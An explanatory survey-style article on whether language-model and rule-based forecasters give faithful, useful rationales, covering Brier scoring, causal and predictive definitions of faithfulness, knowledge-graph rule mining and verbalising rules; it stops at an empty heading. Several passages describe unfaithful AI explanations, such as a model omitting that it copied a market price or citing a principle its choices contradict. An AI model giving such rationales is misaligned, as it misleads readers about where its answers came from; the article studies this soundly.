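# Faithfulness and usefulness of the explanations language models give for forecasts

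## Forecasts, rationales and what "faithful" means

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make such forecasts about elections, interest rates and wars, usually with a few paragraphs of reasons, called the rationale. Some organisations publish both. For example, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, an academic group that monitors American democracy, lets visitors search the probabilities and rationales of three commercial AI forecasters. Most readers will take a rationale as an account of where the number came from. A rationale is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes how the model produced the number, though researchers still disagree about how to make that idea precise.

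### How a model produces a number and a text

In the simplest arrangement, the model receives one long prompt. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies a small forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, whose prompt contains instructions, the question, some background and a handful of retrieved news articles. The model first writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, with each new word depending on the prompt and everything it has written so far. It then gives an answer and a confidence in a fixed format that a program can read.

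Competitive systems have more parts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the pipeline of Cassi AI, a company that led the public benchmark ForecastBench in July 2026. The pipeline splits the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, fetches current material and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then forecast, and another language model reads their reasoning and issues the final number. Such a pipeline produces several texts for each forecast, and the reader may see only one of them.

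Sarfati and colleagues describe a common training method that rewards the model when an automatic check finds its answer correct, sometimes with an added reward for well-calibrated confidence. Neither reward depends on whether the model's written reasons match what influenced its forecast.

### Scoring the number

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions:

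$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model gives each of ten events a probability of 0.70, and seven of them happen. Each of the seven adds (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 to the total, each of the other three adds (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49, and the average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A model that gives every event a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

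On these ten questions the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. The events it put at 70% happened 70% of the time. Its Brier score is still only a little better than it would get by answering 50% every time, because the score depends on telling likely events from unlikely ones as well as on calibration. A second forecaster that gave 0.90 to the seven events that happened and 0.10 to the other three would be slightly less well calibrated, since its 90% events happened every time, but it would score 0.01.

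The forecasting company FutureSearch ran a leaderboard from June to August 2026. The best single model on it, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.116 on 2,015 yes-or-no questions, and the company's own combination of several agents scored 0.112. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by 0.26 points per question, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference was far from statistically significant. However, in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), agents built on eight frontier models did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 on about a quarter of the questions.

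### Four questions about one rationale

In an invented example, a model has to forecast whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by the end of March. The prompt contains three news articles. One reports that inflation has fallen for a third month, another reports that hiring is weak, and the third quotes a member of the rate-setting committee who urges patience. The prompt also gives the current price on a prediction market, 0.68. Traders there buy contracts that pay 1 if the cut happens, so the price is roughly a probability. The model returns 0.70. Its rationale cites falling inflation and weak hiring as reasons to expect a cut and the official's caution as a reason for doubt, but it does not mention the market price.

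The set-up is realistic, because ForecastBench also gives its forecasters a market price on some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, counted 442 forecasters there that scored worse than they would have by copying the price.

A reader might ask four things about the central bank rationale:

1. Are the stated reasons true?
2. Do they support the number?
3. Did they produce it?
4. Do they help the reader?

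Suppose the model took the market price and added 0.02. The articles are accurate, and two arguments for a rate cut against one for waiting reasonably support a forecast near 0.70. The reasons are then true and support the number, but they did not produce it. Now suppose the model ignored the price and relied on the articles, but the reporter who wrote about inflation had misread the official table. The reasons then produced the number, but one of them is false. Reasons can also be true and produce the number without supporting it. Suppose an article reported that the bank would cut 200 jobs, and the word "cut" raised the model's forecast. A rationale that cited "cuts announced at the bank" would accurately describe the news and what influenced the model, but it would give no reason to expect lower interest rates.

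Helpfulness is also separate from the other properties. A reader who hadn't heard about the hiring figures learns something from the rationale even if the model copied the price. A complete printout of the model's internal activations would record what produced 0.70 but would be useless to someone arranging a mortgage.

Hiding the market price causes a harm peculiar to forecasting, because readers may count the same evidence twice. A reader who sees a market probability of 0.68 and a model forecast of 0.70, apparently based only on the news, may treat them as independent evidence. Starting from even odds, the reader would multiply odds of 2.125 by 2.33 to get about 4.96, a probability of 0.83. If the model only copied the market, there is only one piece of evidence, and the probability should be near 0.68.

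The outcome at the end of March will not show where the number came from. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the bank cuts and 0.49 if it holds, whether the forecaster copied the number or reasoned its way to it, because the formula contains only the probability and the outcome. The bank might cut for a reason that the articles did not mention and the traders did not foresee, such as the sudden failure of a large lender. A long run of outcomes would show whether the forecaster is any good, but not what method it uses.

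The reverse mistake is to draw a conclusion about the central bank from a faithful rationale. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish reliability, which compares the model's predictions with what happens, from faithfulness, which compares the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model works the way the world does, and Oh and Jin argue that even perfecting both would not establish this. Their subject is scientific models, but the point also applies to forecasts about the central bank. A model could read only the market price, forecast every decision correctly, and name the price as its only reason. Its rationale would be faithful, but the price would not have caused the committee to cut rates.

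### Plausible, faithful and useful

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language-processing models. In it, plausibility means how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness means how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Both ideas are older (Jacovi and Goldberg trace "faithful" in this sense to a 1985 paper), but they found that many researchers confused the two. In the worst case they describe, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the explanation convincing, and wrongly takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

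Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can rate how plausible an explanation is but not how faithful it is, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use the correct answers, since an explanation of a wrong prediction can be as faithful as an explanation of a right one.

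An explanation can be useful or plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect the system's reasoning. A forecaster whose rationales became vague whenever its forecasts were poor would help readers in much the same way.

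Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call usefulness "actionability", meaning whether an explanation helps people decide and act. They hold that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", which seems too strong for forecasts. A reader can look up the hiring figures and weigh the argument about inflation regardless of how the model reached 0.70, and Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate. Their warning does apply to a reader who uses the rationale to decide how much to trust the forecast, or whether to treat it as independent of the market.

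Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is far shorter than the computation it explains, so it leaves things out, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked instead for measures of how faithful an explanation is on a given task or range of inputs.

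### The causal definition

Researchers have mostly tested faithfulness in one of two ways. One uses a causal definition, under which a rationale is faithful if the factors it states moved the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) connects this definition with a tradition in the philosophy of science that treats a causal explanation as a set of claims about what would happen if somebody altered the thing explained. Under this definition, the central bank rationale implies that the model would have given a different number if the articles had been different.

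In an invented example, a model forecasts 0.70 when the prompt contains both articles and a price, 0.69 with the price alone, and 0.52 with the articles alone. Its rationale cites the articles and omits the price. Removing the articles changes the forecast by 0.01, while removing the price changes it by 0.18. The rationale is therefore poor by the causal definition, even if it reads sensibly.

When the model reasons in writing before it answers, the definition can also require the written text to carry the influence on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a path from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. The reasoning must contain the information the answer needs and help cause the answer, and the prompt must not affect the answer except through the reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) contrasts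 two standards. One compares each written step with the correct step, and the other tests whether the answer depends only on the written step, whatever the prompt contained. A model can meet the first standard without being faithful, by writing a tidy justification for an answer it had reached some other way.

Causal tests can also disagree. Suppose the invented figures are changed so that the articles alone give 0.69 and the price alone also gives 0.69. Keeping only the cited articles then hardly changes the forecast, so the rationale looks good on the measure called sufficiency. Deleting them also hardly changes the forecast, so the rationale looks bad on the measure called comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders,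 but it does not conclude that one of them must be wrong. Requiring an explanation to represent the model accurately leaves open which comparisons count, so whoever runs the test has to justify the choice by how the explanation will be used. A reader worried about counting the market twice has good reason to prefer comprehensiveness, because it reveals that something the rationale doesn't list also supports the forecast.

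### The predictive definition

The other definition concerns prediction and leaves mechanism aside. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it lets an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs, a property also known as simulatability. In one of the paper's examples of an unfaithful explanation, GPT-5.2 was given a traffic dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, although an observer relying on that principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

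The two definitions often agree, but they can conflict. Suppose the central bank model bases its forecast only on the market price. Traders read the news, so good inflation figures and a high price occur together in most real questions of this sort. An observer who believes the rationale will expect a lower forecast when inflation rises, and will usually be right because the price will have dropped too. The rationale therefore meets the predictive definition but not the causal one. Detecting this requires pairing encouraging articles with a low price and checking which the forecast follows.

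The result therefore depends heavily on which "similar inputs" the tester picks. Mayne and colleagues took theirs from real records, because artificial edits tend to produce unnatural cases. This is sensible for patient data, which made up part of what they used. For forecasts, though, news and price could move together in most real records, and the test would then miss the copying.

Conversely, a rationale can correctly identify what moved a forecast and still not let an observer predict the next one. For example, it may name inflation as the deciding factor without mentioning that the forecast falls sharply once inflation passes 2.5%.

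*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability both as a special case of faithfulness and as a way to measure usefulness. This is reasonable because being able to predict what a forecaster will do is useful, whatever the cause of its behavior. But an explanation may score well only because it correlates with that behavior, without showing what causes it.

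### Before the answer, after it, or from another system

How a text could have contributed to a forecast depends on when it was written and what wrote it. A chain of thought comes before the forecast, and what a model has already written influences what it writes next. The chain of thought can therefore shape the forecast, but experiments are needed to establish whether it did.

If a model writes its explanation after giving a forecast of 0.70, the explanation cannot have produced that number. At best, it accurately reports how the model reached the number, and Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models can do this. They argue that a model's explanations come from the same process as its predictions, without access to information about that process. Mayne and colleagues have evidence that weakens the strong form of this claim. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and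 Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. A model's own explanations helped observers predict it better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The natural interpretation is that models have some self-knowledge. But the study measured only how well observers could predict the model, and its questions were short profiles and dilemmas, without news articles or market prices that an explanation could leave out.

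The explanation may also come from a different system. A second language model might receive the question, the three articles and the forecast of 0.70, and write reasons for that forecast. If nobody showed it the market price, it could not mention the price, even if it were instructed to be honest. Jacovi and Goldberg used a similar arrangement, a text generator trained on human-written explanations, as their example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

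A second system is better used to put the output of a more transparent method into plain language. Herrewijnen and colleagues favour this but warn that the second system may over-interpret, omit things or invent causes. This approach requires checking both whether the method's explanation matches the forecast and whether the plain-language version matches that explanation. The transparent method needs testing as well. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify before relying on it.

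### Credit for explaining a decision

A rate cut is a human decision, so a rationale for forecasting one reads much like an explanation of why the committee will act. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that language models have not yet earned credit for explaining decisions. The paper distinguishes this from predicting decisions and generating rationales for them. A model deserves credit for prediction if it gets people's choices right on new cases, and for generating rationales if experts find its accounts coherent and psychologically informed. It deserves credit for explanation only if its accounts track what actually generated or shaped the decision, and the usual evidence does not show that they do.

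Wang imagines a predictor that exploits correlations, paired with a narrator that writes persuasive reasons for whatever the predictor outputs. The pair is accurate and convincing, but it may contain nothing about why anyone chose as they did. Passing a test that this pair would also pass is therefore not evidence that a model can explain people's choices. Wang adds that people can do the same thing, as in a 2005 experiment where subjects gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly swapped. Wang considers reasoning text stronger evidence when it improves a model's predictions, but it could still be a rationalisation that happens to improve the score.

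Wang sets four conditions for granting the stronger credit, which also apply readily to the central bank. First, the claim must have a specific target, for instance that this committee gives inflation more weight than hiring. Second, the evidence must distinguish the account from weaker rivals, such as a narrator that saw only the decision and made up reasons afterwards. Third, the evidence must suit the target, so one would look at past meetings where inflation and hiring pointed to opposite decisions, and fix the expected result in advance. Finally, the conclusion should cover only what was tested, which here is one committee over one period. Where there are only past records and no independent source of variation, Wang thinks the accurate description will often be that the model has proposed a hypothesis.

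Some researchers would object that accurate prediction is the main scientific goal, and others that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps its user. Wang can accept both positions, provided that neither accurate prediction nor a helpful rationale is taken as knowledge of why the decision happened. A third objection is that people's own accounts of their decisions are unreliable too. Wang replies that this is why psychologists treat such accounts as data to check. The reply seems right, since the unreliability of both people's and models' accounts is no reason to trust either.

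Wang treats a model's faithfulness to its own computation as a separate question. Showing that inflation drove the model's forecast would not show that inflation drove the committee's decision. The two claims require similar proof, but the evidence is much easier to get for the model. Nobody can rerun the March meeting without the inflation report, but anyone with access to the model can delete the market price from the prompt and ask again.

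## How rules mined from a knowledge graph produce a forecast

Some forecasters make that experiment unnecessary because they compute the forecast from past events with a short formula, so anyone can work out on paper what each event contributed. The clearest examples use a temporal knowledge graph, a store of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation, an object and a time. One fact is (Angela Merkel, discuss by telephone, Barack Obama, 22 July 2014). The store is a graph because one can draw the people, organisations and countries as points and each fact as a dated arrow between two of them.

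The facts come from event databases such as the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which records conflicts, protests and diplomatic contacts. Researchers often use ICEWS14, an extract for 2014 with 7,128 entities and 230 kinds of relation. The Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) takes events from news around the world in 15-minute steps.

The forecaster receives a fact with a future date and a missing part, such as (Merkel, consult, ?, 9 August 2014), and ranks the entities that might fill the gap. A common measure of accuracy is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. The forecaster scores 1 on a question if the correct entity comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, and the MRR is the average score over all questions. Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2025) point out in *CountTRuCoLa* that every test question has a correct answer.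 The forecaster has to pick whom Merkel will consult but never has to judge whether she will consult anybody, whereas a forecast about an interest rate cut has to allow for the possibility that no cut happens.

### From past events to rules

*TLogic* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that learns rules from such a graph and forecasts with them. For each relation, the program picks a random fact with that relation and walks backward in time from it. Starting from (Merkel, consult, Obama, 9 August 2014), it moves to Obama and picks an earlier fact that involves him. It takes up to three such steps, never forward in time, and the last one must lead back to Merkel. If no fact does, the program abandons the walk. In the version that worked best, the program favours facts close in time to the previous one, and each extra day between them divides a fact's chance of being picked by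 about 2.7.

A one-step walk might return to Merkel through the telephone call of 22 July. The program then replaces the names and dates with variables and keeps the order of events:

$$(E_1, \text{consult}, E_2, T_2) \leftarrow (E_1, \text{discuss by telephone}, E_2, T_1), \quad T_1 < T_2$$

The rule's body is to the right of the arrow and its head is to the left. Under this rule, a party that has telephoned another will later consult that party. Longer rules can connect three or four parties. In one the program found in ICEWS14, a country has given military aid to a second, a third declares that it intends to protect the second, and the first then gives military aid to the third.

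Many of these rules often fail, so each one gets a confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{cases where the head followed the body}}{\text{all cases of the body}}$$

The program estimates a rule's confidence from a sample of 500 cases. The telephone rule has a confidence of 0.57, and the military aid rule 0.75. Because the rules contain no names, they also work for people and countries absent from the original data. When Liu and colleagues applied rules learned from 2014 data to the events of 2018, which involve about three times as many entities, the MRR was 0.292, compared with 0.298 for rules learned from 2018 data.

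### Will A give aid to B?

To make a forecast, the program takes the rules for the relation in question, starting with the most confident, and looks for past facts that match their bodies. Researchers say that a rule "fires" when it finds a match. Each match proposes a candidate, and the program stops once it has enough of them (20 in the best configuration). Each rule that fires for a candidate gives it a score:

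$$s = a \cdot \text{confidence} + (1-a)\, e^{-\lambda d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of days since the earliest fact in the matched body, $\lambda$ sets how fast old events lose weight, and $a$ sets how much the score depends on confidence versus recency. If a rule has matched several times, the program uses the match with the smallest $d$. Liu and colleagues got their best results with $a = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

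In an invented example, the question is which country A will give aid to, and B is one of the candidates. Two rules fire for B:

| What happened | Confidence | Days ago | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B negotiated | 0.40 | 5 | 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.50 |
| A declared an intention to aid B | 0.60 | 20 | 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.37 |

The program combines the scores with a formula called noisy-OR, which treats each rule as a separate chance of being right:

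$$1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i) = 1 - (1 - 0.50)(1 - 0.37) \approx 0.69$$

B would score 0.37 without the negotiations and 0.50 without the declaration, so the negotiations matter more to this forecast. Their rule has the poorer record, but they carry more weight because they are more recent.

### Why 0.69 is not a probability

The score of 0.69 is for ranking B against other candidates. Liu and colleagues chose noisy-OR to produce something like a probability, but 0.69 does not mean a 69% chance of aid. The system's questions assume that A will give aid to somebody, and the confidences have no deadline. A confidence of 0.40 means that aid followed 40% of past negotiations at some later point in the data, whether a week or ten months afterwards.

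The recency term also distorts the scores. A rule with a confidence of only 0.01 that fired yesterday scores 0.005 + 0.452, or about 0.46. Two such rules would together give a candidate 0.71, more than B gets from two sensible rules.

Noisy-OR also assumes that the rules are independent. If A and B negotiated at a summit and A announced its intentions there, both rules respond to the same event and the formula counts it twice. Gastinger and colleagues measured the effect on ICEWS14 with their own rule-based forecaster, CountTRuCoLa. When they combined up to 100 rules for each candidate, the top candidate had an average score of 56.6% but was correct only 34.0% of the time. When they used only the strongest rule, the scores were too low, averaging 27.1% when 32.9% of the top candidates were correct. The best compromise used ten rules and gave each successive one less weight. The average score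 was then 42.2%, and 35.9% of the top candidates were correct. These scores were still too high, so anyone publishing them as probabilities would first have to adjust them against past results.

### What the fired rules explain

The formula computes B's score from only the rules that fired, their confidences, the dates of the matching facts and two fixed settings. A rationale that lists all of these is faithful in the causal sense, and a reader can check it with a calculator. Keeping only the listed rules reproduces the score exactly, and B has no score if they are all deleted. Liu and colleagues note that this stage involves no randomness, so the same rules and facts always give the same ranking.

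For about 3% of the questions on ICEWS14, no past facts matched any rule, and the program fell back on how often each entity had appeared with that relation. In those cases, the only faithful rationale is that B has often received aid. Explaining why B ranks above another candidate requires both candidates' rules. The rules also depend on which walks the program happened to sample. Overall accuracy hardly changed across five runs with different random seeds, but two runs could still reach the same ranking through somewhat different rules.

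As in the central bank example, a faithful rationale does not establish what causes the event. The rule with the highest confidence (0.963) that Liu and colleagues print forecasts a demonstration by one party against another after two riots and a public statement between them. All four events could belong to one period of unrest, so the rule does not show that the statement caused the demonstration. Likewise, Country A may have decided on the aid months ago, and that decision may have led to both the negotiations and the declaration. Gastinger and colleagues attribute some of the short-term repetition in GDELT to media coverage, so a rule mined from that dataset may partly describe how newspapers follow a story.

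The rules can also produce an absurd forecast, and the list of rules given to explain it would still be faithful. Amalvy and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Known Facts*, used TLogic to generate plausible facts for 2026, which a language model then put into sentences. They had to filter TLogic's output against the database's list of permitted combinations, because TLogic could predict, for example, that the city of Taipei would acquire the programmer Linus Torvalds as its doctoral adviser.

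It is hard to make an explanation both complete and short. In an example from Gastinger and colleagues, the program had to forecast whom a politician would consult. The correct candidate scored about 0.22, mostly from one rule with a confidence of 0.17, which fired because four days earlier the politician had expressed an intention to meet that person. That rule makes a good one-sentence reason. But TLogic's best configuration learned 7,858 one-step and 11,718 three-step rules from ICEWS14, and if hundreds of them fire for one candidate with similar scores, no short reason will be complete. Showing only the top three would mislead readers about how much those rules contributed, even if each was described accurately.

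Shorter rules help somewhat and reduce accuracy only slightly. TLogic's MRR on its validation questions was 0.412 with one-step rules alone and 0.437 with rules of all lengths. CountTRuCoLa allows at most one earlier event in each rule. It instead learns, for each rule, how quickly the event loses its predictive value and whether repetition increases that value. Gastinger and colleagues say they did not test whether people understand the resulting explanations.

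### When a neural network chooses the path

Other forecasters display a path through the graph that resembles a rule but has a different role in the computation. TimeTraveler, from 2021, uses reinforcement learning to train a program that starts at the subject of the question and moves from fact to fact, earning a reward when it reaches the correct entity. The program did follow the path displayed, but a neural network chose each step, and the path does not show why the network preferred it to the alternatives. If the program reaches B through the negotiations, a reader cannot tell from the path what it would have done without them.

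Graph neural networks depart further from the rule-based design. They represent each entity as a list of numbers and repeatedly mix in the numbers of its neighbours, so that A's list comes to reflect its negotiations, its declarations and everything else that A and its partners have recently done. The score for B is computed from these lists, so one cannot look up how much any single fact contributed. Some systems attach weights to facts or paths and display those with the highest weights. CognTKE, from 2025, does this with paths of up to four steps, but Gastinger and colleagues object that key steps between the paths and the answer remain a black box. The displayed paths may well have influenced the forecast, but to find out how much, one has to remove them and run the system again, as with a language model.

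In a newer system, MS3M, a true reason for a forecast can still be only part of its basis. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Selective State-Space Memory for Temporal Knowledge Graph Extrapolation*, combine a neural network's score for each candidate with a correction for how often and how recently the same fact has occurred. In one of their examples, the system had to predict whom China would express an intention to cooperate with. The network alone ranked the correct answer, Japan, 37th. The correction moved Japan to first place because the same fact had occurred 26 times before, most recently the previous day. Those 26 occasions clearly mattered, and citing them would be accurate. But the correction is only added to the network's score, so the full ranking still depends on numbers that no reader can interpret.

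### Language models that write rules or read the facts

Language models can be used at two points in this process, with very different consequences for the rationale. In *Large Language Models-guided Dynamic Adaptation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the model helps write the rules. The paper's system, LLM-DA, first samples rules from past events, much as TLogic does. It then gives GPT-3.5 these rules and a list of relations similar to the one in question, and prompts it to generate as many more rules as possible. LLM-DA computes each rule's confidence on more recent data, returns the weak ones to GPT-3.5 with fresh examples, and repeats this five times.

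This use of a language model leaves the guarantee intact. GPT-3.5 might propose a rule for a bad reason or for none, but the rule's weight depends on its record in the data, and anyone can still see when it fired. The guarantee fails at a later step, where LLM-DA mixes the rule-based score with the score of a graph neural network:

$$\text{final score} = \alpha \cdot \text{rule score} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{network score}$$

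On ICEWS14, Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9. Because the two scores may be on different scales, this doesn't mean that the rules supply 90% of the result. Accuracy fell when they used the rules alone, partly because the rules produced no suitable candidate for some questions. A list of fired rules therefore explains LLM-DA's forecasts only in part, and may not explain its forecasts for those questions at all.

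In *GenTKG* (Liao, Jia and colleagues, 2023), rules only select the evidence, and a language model makes the forecast. The rules retrieve up to 50 past facts about the subject, which the system writes into a prompt in date order. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Liao and colleagues had trained on 1,024 examples, then names the answer. Its instructions are to give no explanation. In the aid example, the prompt might contain the negotiations, the declaration and 48 other facts, and the model would answer "B". The rules would explain why the negotiations were in the prompt, but not whether the model used them. It might have relied on another fact in the prompt, or on something it had learned about the two countries in training.

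Liao and colleagues did show that the selection of facts matters. GPT-3.5 gave the right entity as its first answer on 26% of questions when rules chose the facts, compared with 16% under an earlier method that mostly took the latest ones. This result measures the effect of the whole set of facts, averaged over many questions, and does not identify the fact behind any single answer. In *Temporal Evidence-Parameter Co-Alignment for LLM Reasoning over Temporal Knowledge Graphs*, Jiapu Wang (2026) calls existing language-model methods in this field "largely opaque". That description covers both GenTKG and LLM-DA, although Wang was also the first author of the LLM-DA paper.

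### What traceable forecasts cost in accuracy

The gap in accuracy between neural and rule-based forecasters is small, which matters because few people would accept a much worse forecast to get a better rationale. Gastinger and colleagues compared both kinds on nine datasets, including POLECAT, which records cooperative and hostile political events from 2018 to 2022. The table gives the MRR in per cent on four of them.

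| Forecaster | Method | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 | GDELT | POLECAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLogic | rules | 42.5 | 29.6 | 19.8 | 22.8 |
| CountTRuCoLa | rules | 45.0 | 32.8 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Recurrency Baseline | assumes that past facts recur | 37.4 | 28.7 | 24.5 | 19.8 |
| TimeTraveler | reinforcement learning | 40.8 | 29.1 | 20.2 | no result |
| RE-GCN | graph neural network | 42.1 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 17.5 |
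| CognTKE | neural network that displays paths | 46.1 | 35.2 | ran out of memory | 28.7 |

CognTKE scores one to three points higher than CountTRuCoLa on the datasets where CognTKE could run. On GDELT, a method that simply assumes history repeats itself beat every other method, which suggests that many of these questions need little reasoning.

Liao and colleagues report that GenTKG ranked the right entity first on 36.9% of the ICEWS14 questions, against 33.2% for TLogic, but ranked it in the top ten on only 53.5%, against 60.2%. These results came from Llama 2, which is several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would do with the same facts.

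In the newest comparison, from November 2026, Xu and colleagues report an MRR for MS3M of 47.8% on ICEWS14 and 24.3% on GDELT. They include neither TLogic nor CountTRuCoLa, and their figures for the older systems differ slightly from those of Gastinger and colleagues, but MS3M seems to lead the best rules by about three points on ICEWS14 and less than one on GDELT. Its advantage may be larger on questions whose answer had never appeared with that subject and relation before, which made up 38% of the ICEWS14 questions. On these, MS3M's MRR was 14.4%, against 8.3% for CognTKE. On questions whose answer appeared among the subject's latest events, MS3M's MRR was 75.8%.

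## Turning rules and graph paths into sentences

A list of fired rules and confidences explains a forecast exactly, but few people would want to read one. Even the labels can be hard to read. For example, Freebase, a large general-purpose knowledge graph, has a relation labelled "/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team". Researchers use the term "verbalisation" for turning such rules, or paths through a graph, into ordinary sentences. The methods differ mainly in how much they leave to a language model. The more they leave to it, the harder it is to tell whether the text still matches the computation.

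### Fixed templates

The strictest method is a text with gaps that a program fills in. For the question of whether A will give aid to B, the result might read:

> B scores 0.69 as the country that A will aid next. A and B negotiated 5 days ago, and in the past data, aid followed 40% of such negotiations. 20 days ago, A declared an intention to aid B, and aid followed 60% of such declarations. Without the negotiations the score would be 0.37, and without the declaration it would be 0.50.

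Every name, date and number in a template's text comes straight from the computation, so the text is as faithful as the list of rules. But it is stiff, and somebody has to write the phrases. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) consider templates impractical because a large graph yields thousands of rules. That objection is weaker for event databases, because one phrase per relation covers every rule that uses it, and ICEWS14 has only 230 relations.

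A template can still contain an error, which then appears in every sentence it produces. *ChainEdit* (2025), which deals with updating the facts stored in language models, puts rules into a fixed "if, then" sentence. Its printed example is a rule that infers that the mother's husband is the child's father. If the arrow in the rule has its usual meaning, the sentence swaps the condition and the conclusion. A reader can find such a mistake by checking the template once, whereas a language model can make a new one in each sentence.

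### A language model that explains rules

Rule2Text has a language model write the whole sentence. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) extended the original experiments in a longer paper with the same main title. A program called AMIE mined the rules from three versions of Freebase and from ogbl-biokg, a biomedical graph that links drugs, diseases and proteins. Each rule has one or two conditions and a conclusion. The rules fill gaps in a database and do not forecast events. For example, one rule is that an accommodation of the type "luxury resort" has a high-end price range.

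In the first round, GPT-3.5 Turbo explained 100 rules twice, once from the rule alone and once with two worked examples in the prompt. The examples made no real difference. Three annotators preferred the explanation written without them for 51 rules and the one written with them for 49. The second round used 100 rules from the two larger versions of Freebase and added the type of each variable to the prompt, for example that an unnamed entity is a sports championship rather than just any event. The third round also asked the model to reason in five steps: identify the parts of the rule, choose a type for each variable, interpret each condition, work out the overall meaning and write the explanation.

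The annotators rated clarity and correctness from 1 to 5. A correct explanation had to include every part of the rule in the right logical order.

| Model and prompt (same 100 rules) | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rule alone | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types and reasoning steps | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini, with types and reasoning steps | 4.45 | 4.53 |
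| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with types and reasoning steps | 4.67 | 4.70 |

The annotators also counted hallucinations. When given only the rule, GPT-3.5 Turbo added an average of 0.22 entities and 0.09 relations that were not in the rule. When the prompt also included types, it added 0.21 and 0.13. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues attribute most of the hallucinations to relations whose label joins two others, because the model made up extra things to account for the long label. They did not count hallucinations in the third round, which tested Gemini. All three models are well behind those of late 2026, which would probably hallucinate less.

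The ratings don't measure whether a sentence conveys how reliable its rule is, and a better model would not fix that. For the hotel rule, Gemini wrote "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range," with no indication of how often the rule holds. AMIE kept any rule with a confidence of at least 0.1, and the annotators saw the rule and an example of it but not its confidence. A sentence that stated a rule without qualification could therefore have received full marks even if the rule failed nine times out of ten. This omission is serious for forecasts, because the strength of a reason depends largely on the rule's confidence.

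Human ratings are slow to collect, so both papers tried language models as judges of correctness. In the short paper, the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the annotators' ranged from 0.22 to 0.53, depending on which model judged which. In the longer paper, Gemini received three scored examples and rated each explanation three times, and the correlation rose to 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.59. This is high enough to flag likely failures for a person to check, but too low to confirm that an individual sentence is correct.

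Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li also had a model guess the types of the variables in each rule from three random examples. It did well overall, scoring 4.53 for correctness, but it described one rule about professional athletes in general as a rule about tennis players. All three examples happened to involve tennis, so the description fit them but was too narrow for the rule.

### Explanations written to fit a known answer

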